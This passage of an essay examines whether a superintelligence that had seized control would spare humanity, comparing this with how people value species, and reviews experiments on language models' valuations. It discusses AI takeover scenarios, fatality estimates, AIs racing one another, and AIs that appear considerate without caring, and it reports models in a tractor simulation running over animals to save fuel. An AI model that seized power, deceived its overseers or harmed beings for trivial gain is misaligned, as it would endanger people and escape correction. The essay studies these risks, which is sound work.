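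The AI might also have many other slight preferences, and one participant suggested that if it had enough of them, each as strong as its concern for people, nothing would be left for people. That is unlikely if each concern gets a fixed share of the AI's resources, since ten million concerns at a billionth each would use only 1 per cent. Conflict between preferences about the same object is a more serious problem. The first commenter pointed out that an AI with a slight wish to preserve the Earth could also have a slight wish to make it more beautiful, or to fill it with a different kind of intelligent life, in ways that killed everyone. Greenblatt replied that keeping people alive would take few resources, even if the AI was destroying the Earth.

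The same participant described an AI that chooses the best use for each block of resources in turn. Humanity might rank quite high every time but never come first. This AI resembles the linear agent, and giving it more blocks doesn't help humanity.

### Bounded and linear values

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers a related question about how the value of the future depends on its size. It compares linear views, on which twice the resources can produce twice the value, with bounded views, on which total value can never pass some limit. The paper estimates that a civilisation could eventually affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value on a linear view, but might achieve nearly all of it on a bounded view with a low enough limit.

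They are discussing moral views rather than the motives of an AI, but the mathematics is the same. Suppose an agent's main goal has a ceiling of 1, and it gets halfway there with one galaxy:

U = x / (x + 1) + b if the whales survive

Here x is the number of galaxies the agent uses. If it has 20 billion and gives up one, it loses only about 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ of the ceiling, so even an extremely weak preference for whales would be enough to save them. The logarithmic agent would lose about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ by giving up the same galaxy, so b would have to be 20 billion times as large.

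This works only if the limit applies to what the agent itself achieves. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, anything one civilisation does is a tiny addition to a huge total. Over so small a range, a curve is nearly a straight line. For example, let A be the value of everything elsewhere, and suppose the agent maximises ln(A + x) + b. If A is enormous compared with R, the agent will pay about bA for the whales however much it owns, which makes it a fixed-price agent. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that views which limit only the difference we make have serious problems as moral theories, but an AI could still have preferences of that kind.

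It also matters whether an agent judges good and bad things together or separately. If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, an enormous surplus of telescopes makes the loss of a species negligible. If it applies the limit to each separately, the loss still counts in full. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation with 10²² stars that makes excellent use of all but one star's worth of resources and does something terrible with the rest. On some bounded views that judge good and bad separately, the misuse of that one star's resources is enough to remove more than half of the future's potential value.

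Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doubt that limits of this kind would protect anyone. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they call a preference satiable if a limited amount is enough to satisfy it. A diver badly wants oxygen, for example, but needs only a limited amount. Most people also want things they can never get enough of, so their preferences as a whole are insatiable. An AI with many goals would want all the resources in the universe if even one of those goals were insatiable.

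This is correct, but wanting more of everything is compatible with giving some of it up. The logarithmic agent is insatiable and still saves the whales. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest when the insatiable goal is linear. Add even a small linear goal to the bounded agent, so that

U = x / (x + 1) + mx + b if the whales survive

and once it is rich the linear part decides. It then pays only if c is less than about b/m, which is again a fixed price.

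In some of their own examples, an agent's strongest preference is less likely to override its weaker ones. They imagine an AI that wants only to paint a car red, and that uses extra resources to become more certain that the car is red and will stay red. Once it has a billion galaxies, another one can hardly increase that certainty. If the AI also cared very slightly about whales, preserving them could easily be worth more to it than the last galaxy. If it didn't care about whales at all, it would take the galaxy anyway.

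### What people's answers imply for a very rich agent

People fall somewhere between the fixed-price agent, whose willingness to pay has an income elasticity of 0, and the logarithmic agent, whose elasticity is almost exactly 1. Most survey estimates for biodiversity and species are between about 0.4 and 0.8. Evidence from other public goods also contradicts a fixed price. Bergstrom notes that if people had fixed prices, rich communities would choose the same public goods as poor ones, and within a community where the rich paid more tax, the rich would always want less public spending than the poor. He reports that the evidence strongly refutes both predictions.

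When the elasticity is below 1, many people who share a given total income would pay much more between them than one agent who holds all of it. Suppose a household with an income of $80,000 would pay $20 for a species. At 0.59, the main estimate for nature in general, one household with 130 million times that income would pay about $1.2 million, while 130 million separate households would pay $2.6 billion in total.

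If an agent becomes still richer and its resources are multiplied by m, the amount it would pay is multiplied by m^ε, where ε is the elasticity of its willingness to pay. The share of its resources it would pay is multiplied by m^(ε − 1). The table multiplies the same household's resources by a trillion (10¹²), to $80 quadrillion.

| Elasticity | Fall in the share it would pay | New share | New amount |
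|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A trillionfold | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | $20 |
| 0.4 | About 16-million-fold | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | $1.3 million |
| 0.8 | About 250-fold | One millionth | $80 billion |
| 1 | None | 0.025% | $20 trillion |

At elasticities of 0.4 and 0.8, the agent would pay a far smaller share of its resources than the household did, but a far larger amount. If saving the species still costs $1 million, the agent saves it at either elasticity. If the cost has grown to a billionth of the agent's resources, or $80 million, the agent saves it at 0.8 but not at 0.4. At any elasticity below 1, a rich enough agent would refuse to give up even a billionth of its resources. This happens when the agent is about a billion times as rich as the household at 0.4, and about 10²⁷ times as rich at 0.8.

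These figures are only illustrations, because they take a pattern from surveys that mostly cover a sixfold range of average incomes and extend it a trillionfold.

An average can also combine people who would behave very differently if they were rich. Suppose half of all households would pay $20 whatever their income, and the other half would pay $20 now and raise their offer in proportion to income. Around today's incomes, the average offer has an income elasticity of 0.5. A trillionfold increase in income would raise the average offer to about $10 trillion, almost all of it from the second group, whereas a constant elasticity of 0.5 would give only $20 million. A single agent might resemble either kind of household, and we couldn't tell which from the average.

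An AI would also differ from a household that had grown rich, because its preferences would come from its training. People's answers to surveys about whales provide little evidence of whether that training would make it willing to pay a fixed amount or a constant share of its resources, or leave it with no concern for others at all.

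## The argument that a superintelligence would spare humanity as people spare species

A very rich agent may save a species it hardly cares about because doing so takes a small share of what it owns. Some AI researchers think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could spare humanity for the same reason. The best-known version of the argument comes from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who made it in 2023 in online exchanges with Nate Soares.

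### Christiano's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People give up a small share of their resources to help weaker beings get what they want.
2. An AI may well have at least a tiny concern of this kind.
3. Sparing humanity would cost a powerful AI only a tiny share of its resources.
4. So an AI that took control may well spare humanity.

Christiano thinks that people collectively give weaker beings much more than a millionth of their resources, and that a trillionth of an AI's resources might be enough for humanity. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that a trillionth is only about $100 a year for people today. He adds that most societies would spend more than that on many minor aims, such as respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in.

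He calls this concern "kindness," in a narrow sense of the word. A kind person cares at least slightly whether the actual cows get what they want, and may still kill them for food but not for a trivial gain. Someone who only likes the look of cows, by contrast, might be happy to replace them with prettier cow-shaped objects.

He begins his case for the second premise with the fact that evolution produced some kindness in people without aiming at it. Such a small concern for others barely hinders whoever has it, so neither natural selection nor AI training would do much to remove it. Companies also train AIs on the writing of people who have this concern, and reward the AIs for behaving considerately. And if an AI ends up with a jumble of loosely related preferences, as people do, there are many chances for one of them to be kind.

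Eliezer Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents that made people kind, including their need to trade favours, their use of empathy to understand one another, and religion. He concluded that an AI was very unlikely to be kind because it would share few of these accidents. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the length of the list. If ten separate accidents each added a little kindness, other minds will probably have had some accidents of their own. This is a reasonable point about averages, but it assumes that the accidents of AI training produce kindness about as often as ours did.

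Humanity is only one example, so people who expect AIs to be kind might be generalising from a human quirk, as they would be if they expected AIs to enjoy ice cream. Christiano replies that any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will kill it, so people didn't pick this question because they happen to be kind. He concedes that an AI would eventually stop being kind if it were trained for long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap.

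He argues only against the claim that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He still thinks a takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, and that handing over control would probably be an irreversible mistake even if everyone survived.

The argument also works only if the AI would give up a larger share of its resources than sparing humanity would take. Christiano treats the share it would give up as fixed however rich the AI becomes, which is true of some weak preferences but not others.

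### What sparing humanity would cost

An AI that wants as many resources as possible has a reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies permanently out of reach. The fastest way to build up its industry might boil the oceans or destroy the biosphere. Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt both think the main drawback of protecting people would be the delay, which they expect to be closer to a month than a year. If the reachable galaxies slipped away at a steady rate over 10 billion years, a month's delay would lose about one part in 120 billion.

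In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt compares three ways of keeping people alive. An upload is a copy of a person's mind that runs on a computer.

| What the AI preserves | Share of its long-run resources |
|---|---|
| Earth, in a habitable state | Probably less than a billionth |
| People in shelters, but not the oceans or biosphere | Less than preserving Earth |
| People as uploads only | Perhaps a trillionth |

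An AI willing to give up only a fixed amount of resources might not leave enough even for uploads. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay about humanity's prospects under more powerful AIs, uses an estimate of 4 billion reachable galaxies. If each galaxy has a hundred billion stars, a trillionth of those stars is 400 million.

Uploading people would take the fewest resources, but it is also the option many people would least want. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the AI makes it without the person's consent and the person would object on reflection.

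He puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that a small motive would fail at about 20 per cent. It might fail because the AI was too impatient to accept a month's delay, because it was racing other AIs, or because it never got round to such a minor aim. That leaves

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for AIs that care a lot about people, or that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industrial expansion causes human extinction at 15 per cent. He adds about 4 per cent for AIs that want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, and about 5 per cent for killing during the takeover itself. The total is roughly 25 per cent. If humanity avoids extinction, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die anyway, so the expected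 share of people who die is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half. These estimates all assume that AIs acting against their developers' intentions have already seized power. They don't include the chance of that happening.

The inputs are guesses, as Greenblatt makes clear, and the answer depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. One reader who found the reasoning sound put the chance that AIs would care even a little at 10 to 15 per cent at most.

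Much of the 85 per cent also doesn't depend on kindness. Greenblatt thinks that other powerful beings, such as aliens, might offer an AI something in return for keeping people alive. He later said that perhaps 60 per cent of his confidence came from trades like this. He gave about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on humanity. The comparison with species supports only this second possibility. By then he had also raised his estimate of the chance that rapid industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25 to 35 per cent.

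### Yudkowsky's sunlight argument

Some people offer a cruder argument, that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone simply because the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky answered it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture all its energy. If r is Earth's radius (6,400 km) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 million km), then leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached Earth would cost the AI a share of

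πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare humanity just because doing so took few resources. It would also need some wish to do so. If it had that wish, it wouldn't need a large Solar System to act on it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

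Several readers thought Arnault was a poor example. He has given around $100 million to charity, which is over a million times $77, his equivalent of what Yudkowsky's gap would take from the AI. He can't send $77 to everyone, because that would cost more than $600 billion, but the AI would have only one Earth to spare. Humanity would also be asking to keep something it already has, which is easier to grant than a request for a gift.

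Another reader replied that humans would not be the only ones the AI could be generous to. Earlier generations of AIs might also want an Earth of their own, and a superintelligence might feel closer to them. People have driven many harmless species to extinction and did not set Africa aside for the other apes. Their national parks are mostly land they could easily spare, and they keep the parks largely for their own enjoyment.

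Yudkowsky is right about the cruder argument, and he says he meant the comparison with Arnault to refute only that. The comparison doesn't refute Christiano's argument, whose second premise supplies the wish to spare people that the cruder argument lacks. Soares makes the same point with horses. Their numbers fell sharply once people had cars, and the rest remain because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that felt this way about people wouldn't kill them, but Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as giving it good values in general.

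### Whether people have this kind of concern

Soares also doubts the first premise. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into wiser creatures that understood friendship. He expects that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it their own values rather than grant its wishes. Similarly, an AI might want to do something for humanity but prefer to spend its resources on an improved version of humanity.

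Even an AI that wanted to satisfy people's preferences could do so in ways they would hate. It might grant any wish, so that only the most careful people would survive their own requests. It might satisfy a baby's present desires without letting the baby grow up. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that the AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or give all animals almost as much weight as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

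Christiano answers that most people who try to help a creature that can communicate will try something else if it strongly dislikes the help. They can see that it doesn't want to die without having a complete theory of what is good for it. He thinks some utilitarians might override its wishes for the sake of a better outcome, but that this is unusual. Another participant points out that a helper who is unsure what to do can leave the creature alone.

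Soares replied that he had a more gradual danger in mind, in which people might agree to each change the AI offered and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. That could happen, but it is a different outcome from everyone dying within a few years. Soares partly accepted this, and the exchange moved him towards the view that an AI with badly chosen goals might keep people and alter them rather than kill them, although at that point he would say only that the chance was at least 1 in 1,000.

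Another objection is that an AI might stop being kind as it became much wiser. It might decide that people alive today deserve no more consideration than all the other minds it could create with the same matter, just as someone who stops believing in the gods stops making offerings to them. One reply is that an AI with some kindness would foresee this and avoid changing its values in a way that horrifies it now. The reply is more convincing if the AI can predict where its thinking will lead. People often can't, and they don't usually regret the views they reach.

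### Pandas, earwigs and botflies

Yudkowsky and Soares address the comparison with conservation in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of the supplement. They mainly argue that an AI will probably have strange desires of its own rather than anything like a wish to conserve nature. But they also argue that such a wish wouldn't help us much, because the human version is selective. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog got little attention before they died out. Many people would happily be rid of the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills about half a million children a year.

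People might also want to change the species they keep. Botflies and screwworm flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. With good enough technology, people might alter these insects so that they anaesthetised their hosts or laid their eggs in plants. An AI might find some human states of mind just as objectionable, and keep a breed of people who no longer felt lonely or no longer had music.

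The evidence on species supports the first half of this argument, since people offer to pay more to protect charismatic animals than others. The second half is less certain. People would change botflies to protect the animals that the flies torment, not because they dislike the flies' inner lives. An AI would need a similar reason to remove loneliness or music from human life, but it would already have one to stop people from keeping chickens in cages. If the AI cared about weak creatures in general, as Christiano hopes, it would want to protect humans, who also harm many other species.

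An AI that picked up a trace of human kindness might also pick up a trace of human cruelty, or of the enjoyment people get from power over others. One participant thought this so serious that, from a selfish point of view, he might prefer an AI that killed everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI could care about people in ways that conflicted with what they wanted, but he thought spite was less likely because he saw nothing for an AI to gain from it during training.

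### Harm for profit and competition between AIs

People spend much more on things that harm animals than on helping them. Someone who gives a little to an animal charity may spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs. UN figures on finance for nature show a similar imbalance. On this view, even if an AI gave humanity a millionth of its resources, it could do us far more damage in pursuing its other aims than that millionth could repair.

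*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason to expect less harm. Farmed animals suffer because people get something valuable from them, and a mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour or bodies. This removes the motive for farming people, but not the danger of side effects. A farmer who clears a wood kills the beetles in it even though he has no use for them. The outcome then depends on whether the AI cares enough to avoid the damage, not on how much it spends on other things, so the question is again how much it would lose by a short delay.

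Competition between AIs could make that delay a much greater disadvantage. If many AIs race for resources and build successors, those that hold back for humanity's sake may lose out to those that don't, until few that care about humanity are left. Giving up resources would hardly matter, since an AI that gave up a billionth of its resources in each of a thousand generations would fall behind by only about a millionth. But a month's delay at the start could make it lose the race. Moving a few days faster gains AIs as a whole almost nothing, but it may win one of them a much larger share. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

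A patient AI could compete as hard as the others and act on its concern once the AIs had reached an agreement, if anyone was still alive. Soares doesn't expect a long struggle, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If so, competition is less of a threat, and more depends on what that AI wants.

### Testing the comparison with species

On the first premise, conservation spending supports Christiano's figure better than the motive he describes. American agencies alone spend more than a millionth of the world's output on protected species, but almost half of their money goes to salmon and steelhead, which people eat. Much of the rest serves a concern like that of David, who wants the species to continue. Christiano's argument requires an AI that cares about individuals, like Carla, who wants individual whales not to drown.

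The difference matters because a few survivors may be enough for someone who values only the species. Conservationists rightly count the California condor as a success, although its numbers had fallen to 22. An AI that rebuilt humanity from 22 people would have saved the species even though nearly everyone had died. In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, its author suggests that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could even let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

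The second premise is about AIs, so facts about people can support it only indirectly. Those facts suggest that well-known, popular animals get more help. An AI trained on human writing would be extremely familiar with humanity, so humanity's position would be closer to the panda's than to the earwig's. But Greenblatt thinks the prominence of people in the training data could also give an AI specific and harmful wishes about what to do with them.

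The third premise may well be true, but people fail to carry out many rescues that would be cheap. American agencies reported spending only $500 on the Delhi Sands flower-loving fly in 2022. If an AI treated humanity as people treat the fly, it would not save us just because doing so took few resources.

Much of this failure comes from free-riding, ignorance and scarcity, which a single powerful AI might not face. It would have no one else to leave the task of protection to, and it would know that people existed and how its plans would affect them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that endangered species now tend to be those that are costly to protect, because they are hard to monitor, require many people to cooperate, or cause damage themselves. An AI with a secure lead could protect humanity without these difficulties.

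Some of the failure would remain. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations hardly ever carry out very small aims unrelated to the rest of what they do, even when these need few resources, since even a trivial task takes some attention. He thinks a superintelligence would be better at this, because it could assign a few of its many processes to the job, but he still considers neglect a real possibility. Simple indifference would remain too. One commenter, pointing to humanity's treatment of indigenous peoples and extinct species, argued that wanting something matters only if one wants it enough to act. Another answered that people do make some effort to save endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would keep humanity alive. That fraction would probably be enough, but the first commenter replied that we wouldn't get to choose what kind of existence it supported.

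### Where the comparison breaks down

Whales can't tell anyone what they want. Carla has to guess whether a whale would prefer fewer nets or more krill, and David can treat a captive population as a success without hearing an objection from the animals. People can say that they don't want to die, live in a zoo or become uploads, and they have said so at length in the texts AIs learn from. An AI with even a little of the concern Christiano describes would therefore avoid the worst mistakes much more easily than a conservationist does.

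Being able to speak may help less with harder questions. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that people would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it wanted to follow them. He compares this to humans trying to serve the interests of ants. Ants might be able to ask for sugar and a dry nest, but they lack the concepts to advise us on a trade agreement or power station that would affect them. People could likewise tell an AI to keep them alive but be unable to understand most of the choices that would shape their lives.

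Humans are also more dangerous to a superintelligence than whales are to humans. Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, so the first has a reason to get rid of them. Carl Shulman replied in the same discussion that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with that person's body. If he is right, the threat adds hardly anything to the resources needed to spare people once the AI is secure. The threat matters more during the takeover, when a weaker AI might find it safer to kill people than to guard them.

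People choose what AIs learn from and which behaviour to reward, whereas no endangered species had any part in shaping human preferences. This advantage is probably the best reason to expect a little concern from an AI, but how much it helps depends on what the training produces. Human writing contains cruelty as well as kindness, and rewarding considerate behaviour may teach an AI to appear considerate without caring about anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares warn on the If Anyone Builds It site that acting kindly 95 per cent of the time does not make an AI 95 per cent kind, because many motives could produce the same behaviour while people can still correct the AI.

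## Whether language models' valuations respond to quantity

Researchers can study some effects of AI training by giving old survey questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. These models learned from human writing, so they might have picked up people's insensitivity to numbers.

### A referendum on clean water

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a survey that Vossler and colleagues published in 2023. The original respondents lived in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins and voted on taxes to improve water quality, which the survey graded from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). The programmes would raise all the water by one level, bring it all up to at least Level 3, or bring it all up to at least Level 2. Each programme could cover the household's own watershed, another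 watershed of the same size, or the whole region, about 25 times as large.

The models voted on all nine programmes at ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years, and at household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. Each model voted ten times on every combination, for a total of 16,200 votes.

The models voted as advisers to a household of four. An adviser who recommends paying less for a better programme has made a mistake, whereas a person who offers less for it may just be confused. However, the votes measure only what a model would have a household spend, not what the model itself would give up.

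The simplest test is whether support falls as the tax rises. In the first round, which covered the six watershed programmes at a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000, or 4 per cent of income. At that tax, GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 never. Alexander and Kling did not test whether the order of "yes" and "no" in the question mattered, so Haiku may simply have had a habit of saying yes.

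A model's willingness to pay (WTP) for a programme was the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes. If at least half were still yes at $3,000, its WTP was known only to be above that, and a comparison between two such programmes couldn't be scored. This happened with many comparisons, especially for the older models and the richest household.

Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every test of price, scope and income that Alexander and Kling could score. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, gave the whole region a lower value than the local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons.

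These tests check only whether WTP moves in the right direction. A fitted curve gives estimates of how far it moves, here for a household on $75,000:

| Improvement | Respondent | WTP for own watershed | WTP for whole region | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $1,463 | 0.07 |
| One level | Terra | $1,623 | $2,066 | 0.07 |
| One level | People | $316 | $300 | −0.02 |
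| At least Level 3 | Sonnet 5 | $1,220 | $1,058 | −0.04 |
| At least Level 3 | Terra | $1,184 | $1,747 | 0.12 |
| At least Level 3 | People | $217 | $207 | −0.01 |

Sonnet 5's fall is not statistically significant and doesn't appear under the simpler scoring rule. But even the models that passed responded about as weakly to a 25-fold increase in area as people do in many surveys. The weak response may be reasonable, since a household may care mostly about the water near its home.

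The new models differ more from people in the size of their valuations. Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times the human means, and Terra's about six times. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, the models' income elasticity of willingness to pay was 1.0 to 2.2, whereas people's is usually well below one. At an elasticity of 2.2, a household earning $75,000 would pay over five times as much as one earning $35,000.

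The elasticity of at least one describes advice about a household budget over a twofold range of income. It would be reassuring if it described a powerful agent's own generosity. A model could also produce much the same answers with a rule of thumb, such as recommending a fixed share of income and less for distant places. Alexander and Kling therefore treat their tests as evidence that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are correct.

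Models may simply spend other people's money more readily than those people would. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms for a user. The choices generally implied a higher WTP for the rooms' features than human guests have. WTP fell when the user was a student on a tight budget and rose when an employer was paying. Some smaller models seemed to prefer rooms because they cost more.

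### One amount at a time or all together

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how happy or unhappy they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. The answers don't show that a model feels anything, but they do show how its ratings change with the amount. For gains, the fitted curve was

rating = β × amount^ρ

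Here β sets the height of the curve, and ρ is the elasticity of the rating, which corresponds to scope elasticity. When nine chat models rated each amount in a separate prompt, ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. When two of them, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the amounts together, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98.

| How the models rated the amounts | ρ | Effect of a sixtyfold increase, from £0.20 to £12 |
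|---|---|---|
| Separately, nine models | 0.01 to 0.37 | Rating 1.04 to 4.5 times as high |
| Together, two models | 0.87 to 0.98 | Rating 35 to 55 times as high |

People show a similar contrast between separate and joint evaluation. Listing every amount in one prompt might encourage a model to spread its ratings across the scale, so Marks and Vollberg also had the two models rate amounts one at a time with their earlier ratings in view. The exponents were then 0.34 to 0.56, which suggests that comparing amounts affects the ratings even when the prompt doesn't list them all at once.

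The ceiling on the scale may partly explain why the ratings were so flat. A model that gives £1 a rating of 40 can't give £12 a rating of 480. The models' choices didn't show the same flatness. When five of the nine models chose between a gamble and a sure sum, they took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time if it was worth more on average. A model can therefore rate £12 barely above 20p when it sees each alone, and still choose well between them. These results are for small sums of money and may not hold for animals.

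Models also seem to respond less to quantity when they see pictures. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models decided whether to sacrifice some lives to save others, with ratios of lives saved to lives lost ranging from 1:10 to 10:1. Most became much more willing to act as the ratio improved when they read a description of the scene, but their responses often changed less with the ratio when they saw it as an image. This resembles the panda experiment with dots and photographs, but the cause may be different, because a model might also miscount the figures in an image.

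### Utility curves for lives and animals

A different method avoids asking for ratings or prices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer. They assumed that the value of each option x varies from one answer to the next around an average, μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that a model picks x over y is then

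P = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ converts the gap into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks each option half the time. The averages that best fit a model's choices are its estimated utilities.

For outcomes such as saving N members of some group or species, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Two such curves give an exchange rate. If a is 1 for both goats and elephants, and b is 3 higher for elephants, a model is indifferent between one elephant and about 20 (e³) goats. If a differed between the species, the rate would depend on how many animals were at stake. By this method, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

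The logarithm means that going from 10 animals to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. Taken literally, this would be severe insensitivity to numbers, because saving 100 lives for certain would be exactly as good as tossing a coin to save either 10,000 or one, even though the coin toss saves about 5,000 on average.

The literal reading is doubtful, because the curve is calculated from how reliably a model picks one option over another. A model might nearly always choose 20 lives over 10 but often mistakenly choose 1,000 over 1,010. Its curve could then bend even if it valued every life equally. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models value a gamble at closer to the average utility of its outcomes, which gives the literal reading some support, but their examples involve money and elections. It is also impossible to calculate a scope elasticity from these utilities,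 because adding the same constant to all of them changes none of the predicted choices, so a percentage increase in utility has no meaning.

### How much the wording matters

The exchange rates also depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models such choices both as a bare question and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Of the six kinds of outcome, those about animals changed rank most often. All of the animal outcomes involved saving 100 of some species, so the experiment shows how stable the models' rankings of species are, but not whether their valuations change with the number of animals saved.

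The prices that models put on nature are no steadier. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig et al., 2026) put German survey questions about the environment to 31 models, 19 of which gave greener answers than the average German. Most models set the price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide between €50 and €200, below the €300 of damage that Germany's environment agency estimates. Models with greener answers had only slightly higher WTP. In questions about investing in ecosystems, changing "billions" to "trillions" could move the same model's valuation by orders of magnitude, as would happen if the model gave a similar number whichever unit the question used.

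In the water-quality study, the four older models also named the highest tax they would recommend for a household with an income of $100,000. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it had voted every time for a $3,000 tax on a household with a lower income. Letting it reason before naming a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) concludes that no single stable set of dollar values could produce a model's answers to different kinds of prompt.

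People's offers also shift with a survey's wording, but economists can sometimes check them against real payments.

### Varying the number of animals

Few experiments have varied the number of animals at stake. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, used dilemmas in which two boats are sinking and there is time to save only one. One boat carries a person and the other carries 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs. Seven models nearly always saved the person, even when the other boat carried 100 animals, and did so more consistently than adults or children.

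These answers hardly change with the number of animals, but they don't show that the number has no effect on the models' valuations. A model that valued a person as much as 1,000 dogs, and counted every dog equally, would give the same answers. A better test would have the models choose between two dogs and 100, or raise the number of animals until their answers started to change.

These dilemmas were also probably in the models' training text, as Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge. The same problem affects any scope test based on a published survey. Alexander and Kling left out the name of the water-quality scale to make their source harder to recognise, but a model trained on the contingent valuation literature may have learned that WTP is supposed to rise with quantity.

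*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes ANIMA, a set of test questions that treats sensitivity to scope as one of 13 marks of good reasoning. It checks whether a model prioritizes preventing harm to many animals over preventing harm to fewer. The scoring is pass or fail, so a model could pass even if it valued 100 animals only slightly more than one.

### From answers to actions

A model gives up nothing when it says that a household should pay $1,000 or that it prefers elephants to goats. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect the quality of models' work. They first ranked each of seven models' preferences among outcomes, including saving the lives of various animals. Then they told the model that a sponsor would fund one of those outcomes if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition.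 Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models were able to do better work.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to making models give something up to spare an animal. Each of nine models drove two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve. Swerving usually used 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200, and the tractors never ran out.

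Whether the models spared animals depended heavily on their instructions. When told that the crew's score would depend partly on its morality, with no mention of animals, five of six models that reason before answering drove over fewer than 6 per cent of the animals they met. When told nothing about morality, all six drove over more than 84 per cent, killing animals to save about 1 per cent of a tank of fuel that they didn't need. This counts against assuming that an AI will spare weaker creatures whenever doing so requires little sacrifice. But the animals were simulated, and some models reasoned that they were playing a game.

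Even with the moral instruction, some models spared fewer animals when swerving used more fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17 per cent of animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7 per cent when it used 8, while GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95 per cent when swerving used the most fuel. Brazilek and colleagues varied the fuel needed to spare one animal, not the number of animals in the tractor's path, so their results don't show whether a model would use more fuel to spare ten. The fuel also belonged to a farm that the models were working for, whereas an AI that had seized resources for its own purposes would be giving up something it wanted for itself.
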